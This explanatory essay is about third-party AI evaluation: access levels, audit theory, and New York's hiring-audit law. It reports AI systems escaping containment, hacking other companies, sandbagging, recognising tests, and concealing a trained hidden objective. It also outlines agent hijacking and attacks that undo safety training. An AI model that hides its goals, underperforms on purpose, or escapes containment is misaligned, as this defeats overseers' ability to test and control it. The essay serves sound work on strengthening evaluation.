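# When third-party AI evaluation is substantive and when it is only formal compliance

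## What third-party AI evaluators do, and how auditors and certifiers compare

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI model or examines the model's developer, the company that trains and deploys it. Developers also test their own models, which is called first-party testing. One argument for using outside evaluators as well is that they may know things the developer's staff don't, such as how a virologist would plan an experiment. Another is that people who check their own work tend to find what they expected to find. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gave both reasons for using third-party evaluators.

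An outside evaluation is substantive if its result would have been different if the system or practice had been unsafe, and if that result can change what someone does. Formal compliance means meeting the requirement that an evaluation take place, whether or not the evaluation could have found or changed anything.

### Testing a model and examining a company

Most evaluations test a model. Evaluators give it a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR described in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure capability, meaning what the model can do at its best, such as whether it can break into a company's network. Others measure propensity, meaning what the model tends to do, and how often, in a given range of situations, such as whether it lies or strays outside its task.

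The result of a capability test depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. A low score may only reflect weak elicitation. Propensity tests are vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. It may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform to hide what it can do.

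The version of the model that the evaluator gets matters a lot. Training adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its behaviour, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights at one point in training. The developer has many checkpoints of what the public sees as one model. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring process grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour whatever behaviour earned good grades. One continuous stretch of this is called a reinforcement learning run, and the records of the model's attempts are called rollouts.

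Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before public release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Evaluators cannot learn by prompting the model whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

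The other kind of evaluation examines the company. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluator METR asked several developers for access to their most capable internal models and for non-public information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. It wrote a private report for each developer, then released a public report after the developers approved what it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to recur periodically and did not tie it to any product launch. An evaluator can also review a developer's written argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI systems automating AI research, then issued an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

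The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, sorts third-party work into three functions. In confirmation, outsiders check how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow. In robustness work, they apply their own methods or attack the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. In supplementation, they lend expertise or extra hands to the developer's team. OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released to the public, is an example of confirmation. OpenAI trained the model towards dangerous uses to see how bad the worst case might be, an experiment few outsiders have the resources to repeat, and asked outside assessors to criticise the method. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining others. Supplementation seems to be a different kind of work. The forum describes it as less about evaluating safety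 claims than about designing bespoke tests, and an expert who designs tests for the developer is contributing to first-party testing, even if someone else employs them.

### Who the evaluators are

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The best known are research groups, most of them nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own, and has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. Transluce has taken on a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model follows human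 intentions, and SecureBio covers biology.

Commercial evaluators are more varied. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks. Anthropic has engaged Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test safeguards. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes. OpenAI counts Goodfire among its independent assessors, but Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the forum's scheme, Goodfire's work looks closer to supplementation than to a check.

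Governments also run evaluators, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent itself, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026).

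### One engagement, step by step

OpenAI published excerpts from its evaluator contracts in November 2025, so a pre-release test of an OpenAI model is probably the easiest engagement to follow from start to finish. The evaluator is fairly free to test the model and draft the report as it chooses, but the developer decides or can veto nearly everything else.

**Choice of evaluator.** According to NPR, no law required third-party evaluation at the start of October 2026, so the developer decides whether to have an outside test and whom to ask. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline the money. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluator's team in many of its newer engagements.

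The evaluator and the AI company agree on the scope of the evaluation, including which risks the evaluator will examine, on which versions of the model, and for how long. Formally this is a negotiation, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

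**Contract.** The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement, largely on the developer's terms. OpenAI's excerpts define confidential information broadly, including the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's own results from unreleased models.

The developer also controls the evaluator's access. Black-box access lets an evaluator only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets an evaluator inspect or modify the model itself, including its weights and its internal activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Employee-level access extends to systems, documents and staff, on terms comparable to those of the developer's own employees doing similar work. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer for a period, hope for this kind of access. By default, OpenAI provides models that are ready for the public. For some tests it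 adds early checkpoints, "helpful-only" versions that answer even harmful requests, or the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

During testing, the evaluator's staff choose the tasks and prompts, run them and interpret the results, within the time they have. SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but got four, and it cut the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

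The evaluator sends a draft of its findings to the developer for review. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but its contract requires the evaluator to submit its work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The published clause does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse. The developer may also ask the evaluator to redact passages before the report is published.

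**Publication.** The public usually learns of the work from a summary in the system card, the document that a developer issues with a new model. Some evaluators also publish their own reports, as METR and Apollo Research have done after OpenAI reviewed them. The amount of detail made public varies. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks in July and August 2026 examining OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, as Reuters reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

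### Financial audits and product certificates

People who want more from AI evaluation often point to older professions that check other people's work, such as financial auditing. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines the financial statements that a company's managers have prepared and signs an opinion on whether those statements are fair, in all material respects, under a named set of accounting rules. Investors, lenders and regulators rely on this opinion, but it covers only the statements, so a company can pass its audit and go bankrupt the next year. Auditors also state an assurance level, which is their degree of confidence given how deep the examination went. A full audit supports "reasonable" assurance, which is high but short of certainty, while a lighter review supports only "limited" assurance. If managers keep the auditor from seeing evidence needed to reach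 a conclusion, the audit has a scope limitation, and if the limitation is serious, the auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

A product certificate attests something narrower, that a type of product conforms to a published standard. A certification body tests samples, often using a separate laboratory, and many schemes add factory inspections to check that later units match the samples. Shoppers rely on the certificate, mostly without knowing it, and so do retailers and insurers. In an interview for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded an institute to promote AI auditing, gave the example of a vacuum cleaner, whose batteries independent laboratories have tested to make sure they will not catch fire. The certificate covers only the hazards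 in the standard.

An AI evaluator's report is not much like an auditor's or a certifier's. Evaluators told NPR that the field has no standards for how they work with developers or what their reports include, so a reader cannot tell what an evaluator checked just from knowing that a report exists. Unlike a battery design, a model may also change soon after the test, because the developer may retrain it or attach new tools to it.

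### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped containment during testing, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a third outside researcher to help establish what had happened. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that there were 80 "loss of control" incidents at OpenAI. Apollo Research concluded that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest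 in saying this because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing seems right.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge the same day, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and promised outsiders "employee-like access". Within a week more than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control of what they write, among other conditions.

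On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that is legally unenforceable. The companies pledged to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and have a board committee oversee both. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This presumably means as the developer intended, so the evaluator would judge the controls against the developer's own design, whereas a financial auditor applies accounting rules that the company did not write. The accord provides for no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US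 AI accord*), and the companies are to work out standards among themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have each since agreed terms with embedded evaluators, but researchers who saw OpenAI's terms in November complained that the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

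## How a substantive evaluation differs from formal compliance

An evaluation can easily meet only one half of the definition of "substantive". Its result may depend on whether the system is safe while nobody is in a position to act on it, or someone may be in a position to act on a result that doesn't depend on whether the system is safe. Both halves are also matters of degree, since no test catches every unsafe system and no reader acts on every warning. It therefore usually makes more sense to ask how substantive an evaluation is than whether it is substantive.

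An evaluation is substantive only with respect to a particular danger. A test of whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon may be excellent and still not show whether the model would sabotage its developer's code. If a report is vague about which danger was tested, readers can hardly judge the evaluation.

A substantive evaluation also formally complies with a requirement to have one. The worry is about evaluations that only meet that requirement.

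### Rituals of verification and decoupling

Scholars of accounting and organisations noticed this problem long before anyone tested AI models. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) is subtitled *Rituals of Verification*, a good name for checking that people do mainly because others expect it. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) recounts that Power described audits that had spread throughout organisations but were only loosely related to the organisations' purposes. He thought one early sign of this was the growth of units that manage the outside audit, such as audit committees and audit officers.

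Having an internal unit to handle evaluations is, on its own, only a weak sign that a company's compliance is merely formal. The White House accord of September 2026 asks each AI company for two such units, an internal checking team and a board committee, and an evaluator can hardly work without someone inside the company to answer questions. It matters more whether these units pass findings to the people who train and release models or keep the findings from them.

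Organisation theorists call the gap between formal compliance and substance "decoupling". In the classic account, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt the formal structures that the outside world expects, then keep them separate from daily work. Their examples included inspection systems that organisations subvert or make too vague to be useful. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the practice does little to achieve the goal.

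A developer that promises outside testing before every major release and then ships a model without it is engaging in policy–practice decoupling. Anyone could detect this by comparing the developer's releases with the test reports. Means–ends decoupling is harder to see because everyone involved may be working honestly. If Apollo Research is right that the Hugging Face breach arose early in development, then even faithful testing of every final checkpoint would not have addressed that danger. Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and consequential of the two. They expected it to make organisations' internal structures more complex, keep organisations in a state of permanent reform, and divert resources from their core goals.

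Making evaluation mandatory might not help. A study of how stock exchanges spread around the world, cited in a research review by Bromley and colleagues, found that decoupling was more likely in countries that had adopted exchanges under coercion. Stock exchanges are very different from AI testing, so this is weak evidence at most, but it fits the worry that people who do something only because they have to will do as little as they can.

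Wijen (2014) argued in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that stricter rules can reduce policy–practice decoupling, where people don't follow the rules, but worsen means–ends decoupling, where they follow the rules without achieving the intended results. He was writing about voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for fish and timber. In an "opaque" field, observers have trouble seeing what people are doing, working out what causes what, and measuring the results. Rule-makers who fear cheating in such a field write concrete, uniform rules with strong incentives. Those rules are easier to enforce, but they suit complicated and varied conditions badly and leave people little room for judgement. Wijen's argument is theoretical, and the studies he cites on whether sustainability standards work range from a positive effect to none or even a negative one. Still, AI seems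 at least as opaque as forestry. A fixed list of tests would make it hard for a developer to skip one, but it might also keep evaluators running those tests after the main dangers had become ones the tests don't cover.

### The chain from evidence to action

Accounting research offers a more exact way to think about this. DeAngelo (1981) defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. More precisely, she meant the market's estimate of that probability. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, by DeFond and Zhang (2014), equates higher audit quality with greater assurance that the financial reporting is of high quality. That one is broader, since an audit can improve a company's accounts without anyone ever discovering a breach.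 DeAngelo's has the advantage that it comes apart into a product:

audit quality = P(discover the breach) × P(report it, once discovered)

An auditor who finds 80% of breaches and reports half of those scores 0.4. So does one who finds half and reports 80%.

AI evaluation needs two more links. A financial auditor can more or less count on seeing the books, whereas an AI evaluator sees what the developer agrees to show. At the other end, usually nothing obliges a developer to do anything about an AI evaluator's report. So four things have to happen before a fault leads to a change:

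1. The evaluator sees the evidence of the fault.
2. The evaluator detects the fault in that evidence.
3. The evaluator reports it to someone who could act.
4. That person acts.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. These numbers are invented, and none looks especially bad, but their product is about 0.11, so only about one fault in ten leads to action. Raising detection from 0.6 to 0.9 would be a large scientific advance, but it would raise the product only to about 0.16. Even perfect detection would raise it only to 0.175, the product of the other three probabilities. Raising either access or action from 0.5 to 0.9 would do more, giving about 0.19, because a given increase raises the product most when applied to the lowest probability. If all four probabilities were 0.9, about a third of faults would still get through.

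This multiplication is exact if each probability is conditional on the earlier links having held. The 0.6, for example, is the chance of detecting a fault when the evidence was there to see. But improving one link can weaken another, so the other probabilities can't be assumed to stay the same. A developer may open its records only in return for tighter control over publication. If access rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while reporting falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the product is still about 0.11.

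The consequences of an evaluation can also affect how it is done. If a bad finding would stop a lucrative launch, the developer has more reason to limit what the evaluator sees. Removing the consequences wouldn't solve this, because an evaluator who knows that nobody acts on the reports has less reason to look hard.

Averages across developers can mislead too. If half of all developers are open, with every link at 0.9, and half are guarded, with every link at 0.3, each link averages 0.6. That average would suggest that about 13% of faults lead to action, but the actual figures are about 66% at the open developers and under 1% at the guarded ones. If the guarded developers also have the worse faults, which seems plausible, then the worse faults are less likely to lead to action.

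### What a pass is worth

The chain describes what happens to a fault that exists. Someone reading a clean report has a different problem, which is to decide how much safer the system now looks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the answer:

P(unsafe, given a pass) = P(pass, if unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ P(pass)

If 20 out of 100 systems are unsafe, a given system has a 20% chance of being unsafe before any test. A lax test and a strict test might both pass 95% of the safe systems, which is 76 out of 80, but the lax test might also pass 90% of the unsafe ones, while the strict test passes only 20%.

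| | Lax test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass (of 80) | 76 | 76 |
| Unsafe systems that pass (of 20) | 18 | 4 |
| Chance that a system is unsafe after a pass | 19% | 5% |
| Chance that a system is unsafe after a fail | 33% | 80% |

A pass on the lax test lowers the estimated risk that a system is unsafe only from 20% to 19%, while a pass on the strict test lowers it to 5%. Failures also differ between the two tests. Two-thirds of the systems that fail the lax test are safe, so a developer that dismisses a failure will usually be right, and people will learn to ignore the test. If a test passed safe and unsafe systems at the same rate, its result would carry no information, and running it could serve only to comply with a requirement.

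The four-link chain feeds into this calculation. With the numbers used earlier, the evaluator sees the evidence half the time and detects 60% of faults when it does, so 70% of unsafe systems pass. A pass lowers the risk that a system is unsafe from 20% to about 16%. If the evaluator also omits 30% of the detected faults from the report, a clean report lowers the risk only to about 17%.

Readers can't tell from the pass rate alone whether a test is strict or lax. The lax test passes 94 of the 100 systems, but the strict test would pass about as many if only two in 100 were unsafe. Something similar may be true of financial audits. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) judged audit opinions to be highly accurate even though inspections had found deficiencies at a rate of 46%. To judge how much to trust a pass, readers need an estimate of how often an unsafe system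 would have passed, which is the number an evaluator's report is least likely to include.

### Three hard cases

An evaluation can be substantive even if it finds nothing wrong and the developer releases the model as planned. It is substantive if it would probably have found a serious fault had there been one, and if someone would then have acted on the finding. A clean result doesn't show whether an evaluation meets these conditions. One way to get evidence is to plant a known fault and see whether the evaluator's method finds it. Looking for evaluators who always find something works less well, because an evaluator can list a trivial flaw in every report to seem diligent.

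A rigorous evaluation that tests the wrong thing is hard to classify as either substantive or formal. For hiring software that scores applicants, New York City's law requires auditors to compare how often members of each group score above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) objects that metrics of this kind don't represent how employers use the tools. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit shows perfect equality. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and those are 14 men and 6 women, women get interviews less than half as often as men. Even if the auditor's calculations are flawless, an audit that is substantive about medians is close to worthless on who gets an interview, which is what the public thinks it is about.

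The last case is a damning report that nobody acts on. The definition requires only that the result *can* change what someone does, because otherwise any decision to reject an evaluator's advice would turn good work into a formality. OpenAI declined some of the outside recommendations on gpt-oss and explained why in public, which did not make the evaluation a formality. A report that goes to an office with no say over training or release does not meet the definition. A less clear case is a developer whose senior staff read every report and never change anything. An observer can reasonably give the developer the benefit of the doubt after one rejected warning, but after twenty it is hard to believe that the reports can change anything. The fault then lies with the arrangement, not the evaluator, who may have done everything well.

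### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require outside bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), meaning software that scores or sorts people for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to the department's *AEDT FAQ*, the law took effect on 1 January 2023 and enforcement began on 5 July that year.

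An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

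Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selected women at half the rate of men would comply by commissioning the audit, publishing the summary and giving notice, though it might well be breaking other anti-discrimination laws. The drafters left it to others to act on the audits. Job seekers could read them and apply elsewhere, and the threat of a federal case might push employers towards fairer tools.

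Few employers posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen job seeker might. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices, with 11 employers posting both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

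Nobody can know whether some 95% of employers broke the law, because the employers themselves decided whether it applied to them. Under the DCWP's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, yet only one might owe an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit along with a long disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. AI developers currently have even more discretion, since they decide whether to have an outside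 test at all.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that rule. Several said that they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas before the student search began. These findings are consistent with selective publication, though the researchers admit that they don't prove it. If employers post the good results and withhold the bad ones, a job seeker learns very little from a good audit, even if the auditor's method was sound, because nearly every published audit is a pass.

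The employers' incentives explain much of this. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Publishing a bad ratio would give evidence to federal regulators and private lawyers, whose cases could cost far more, and no safe harbour protected employers that published. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine rather than publish. The law's designers counted on fear of federal action to make employers improve their tools, but it also gave employers a reason to hide the results.

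The auditors were also limited in what they could see and measure. Most employers lease their software from a vendor, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor can access the vendor's training data or inspect the software's inner workings. The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that made up less than 2% of the data, and one-fifth of the impact ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Many applicants had not given their sex or race, and the researchers showed that the tools could often be in breach of the four-fifths rule, depending on the missing answers. Finding the audits took the team hundreds of hours. The city appeared to keep no public collection of them, and some employers and auditors replaced each old audit with the new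 one at the same web address.

The DCWP's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was close to a formality, at least until the New York State Comptroller reviewed it. The Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP mostly waited for complaints, although a rejected applicant has almost no way of knowing that a tool was involved or that the law covered it. When the Comptroller's auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. The department had also reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The DCWP had not used its own enforcement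 workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Those changes would strengthen enforcement, but employers would still decide whether the law applies to them. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any system that produces a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, however the employer claims to use it. They also want employers to publish their audits in a common format in a single repository. They credit the law with leading some employers to measure what their tools do, and one employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. By their account, nobody can currently tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring.

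## Access to the model

Evaluators need access to an AI system before they can gather evidence for others to act on. Like New York's hiring auditors, they have often been unable to look inside the system they were testing.

The argument that evaluators need more than a model's outputs goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Casper and colleagues sorted known testing techniques by the access each requires. At the time, as far as the public knew, outsiders testing the leading closed models had little more than black-box access. They concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had, since readers can't interpret the results otherwise, and that more scrutiny requires granting more access. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which stands to gain from deeper access, but their case rests on published techniques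 that others can check.

### What each form of access can expose

Sampling a model's outputs exposes any fault that the evaluator's prompts trigger, but it is much worse at showing that a fault is absent. If a model misbehaves at random in one response out of 10,000, an evaluator who reads 1,000 responses has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and needs about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance. A backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is even harder to find, because more samples won't help unless a prompt contains the trigger. The evaluator also can't tell from the outputs which part of the product produced them. A refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, which someone may later find a way around.

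Reading the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, helps to explain an output. A wrong answer about a pathogen could mean that the model doesn't know, that it is refusing, or that it is underperforming on purpose. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the trace can help tell these apart. The trace may also show that the model has recognised a test, which Apollo Research worried might explain the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A summary of the trace is less useful than the raw text because it may leave out the sentence that matters. Casper and colleagues noted that models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning, and even a raw trace could have the same weakness because the model writes it too.

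Testing a model without safeguards reveals dangerous abilities that refusals hide. An evaluator who gets a refusal from the public version learns that the safeguards held against that prompt, but not what an attacker with a better prompt would get. With a helpful-only model and the filters switched off, the evaluator can estimate the worst case. Switching the filters back on shows how much of the protection comes from them.

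Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the evaluator chooses, can bring out abilities that no prompt draws out. By 2024, researchers had shown that a small number of harmful examples could undo almost all of a language model's safety training. This matters most if customers can fine-tune the model, or if its weights are public or might leak. Enough training will also teach a model things it didn't know, so the evaluator has to show that the model already had the ability before fine-tuning.

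Intermediate checkpoints show when a fault arose and what later training did to it. A final model that never lies during tests may never have learned to lie, or it may have learned to stop lying when it is being tested. An evaluator who has only the final model can't easily tell which happened. Checkpoints from before and after a safety fix also let the evaluator judge whether the fix worked.

An evaluator with access to activations and weights can search for faults more efficiently than by guessing at prompts. The main tool is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each number in the input or the model changed slightly. The evaluator can use it to choose which change to try next. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were strings of apparent gibberish, which a human tester would be unlikely to type. Researchers had computed them on an open model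 and then tried them on the closed ones. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) explains that gradients may also reveal a backdoor whose trigger the evaluator doesn't know.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues gave the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An evaluator might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. However many even-handed transcripts the evaluator reads, the next one could still be biased. But if a classifier trained on the model's activations can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than the transcripts, though not proof, because the classifier might be poor.

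Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives evaluators a partial view of the model's workings. For example, they may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. Evaluators can use these to calculate the chance of a rare answer without having to sample until it appears.

### Three proposed access levels

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the developers that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to fill this gap.

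| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, reasoning trace, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses | AL2 plus activations, gradients, custom training objectives, the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, broad outline of training data, description of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | AL1 plus detailed internal test methods and deployment settings | AL2 plus full internal test reports, breakdown of training data |
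| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The paper matches the access levels to three phrases in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. It acknowledges that this is its own interpretation and that others could read the code differently. AL1 is classed as black-box access, but it gives evaluators far more than an ordinary customer gets. The paper judges that developers can clearly provide AL2 already. For AL3, it reports finding no case of outside evaluators piloting white-box access on a closed model.

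The access levels are meant to reduce two kinds of error. A false negative is a dangerous capability that the evaluator misses. Fine-tuning and white-box attacks reduce false negatives because they reveal abilities that prompting doesn't. A false positive is an overestimate of how dangerous a model is. To reduce false positives, Charnock and colleagues put more weight on time and resources, which let evaluators rerun odd results and understand the context. The public suffers most of the harm from a false negative, but a false positive may needlessly delay a launch, so a developer has a selfish reason to grant at least some extra access.

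### Do some faults stay out of sampled outputs?

The case for deeper access seems to need four premises:

1. Some faults do not show in sampled outputs.
2. Deeper access reveals them.
3. Evaluators have the tools and time to use it.
4. The security cost is tolerable.

A natural objection to the claim about sampled outputs is that a model harms people mainly through its outputs, so a fault that never reaches them is hardly a fault. Along these lines, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because black-box tests are easy to repeat and their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. It also notes that black-box access avoids some of the risks of stronger access, but it leaves open when an auditor needs more.

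This is a good argument for always including black-box tests, but it does little to refute the premise. A fault may well appear in the outputs eventually but not in the small sample an evaluator reads. Test results also stop reflecting how the model behaves in use if the model recognises the test or someone fine-tunes it afterwards. Some faults of this kind almost certainly exist, though nobody knows how common they are.

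### The hidden-objectives experiment

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether deeper access reveals such faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they planted a fault in a language model and asked four teams to find it.

The fault concerned reward models, the automated graders that developers use in reinforcement learning in place of human judgement. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, whatever the user wanted. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

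In one study, four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. The three teams that received the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, attacking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can label. One technique from the study was to have the model write the user's next message, since a model trained to keep a secret in its own replies may be more likely to reveal it when writing as someone else.

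The result is striking, but it rests on one model and four teams, only one of which had restricted access. The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The training data contained documents about the errors the model was exploiting, and a real developer's data would rarely include such documents. Evaluators can also have the model write the user's message without access to the weights, as long as the interface lets them drop the usual chat format.

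### Later auditing experiments

Some later work also suggests that evaluators can miss things when they can only prompt a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that were hiding their abilities. Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than methods that only prompted the model.

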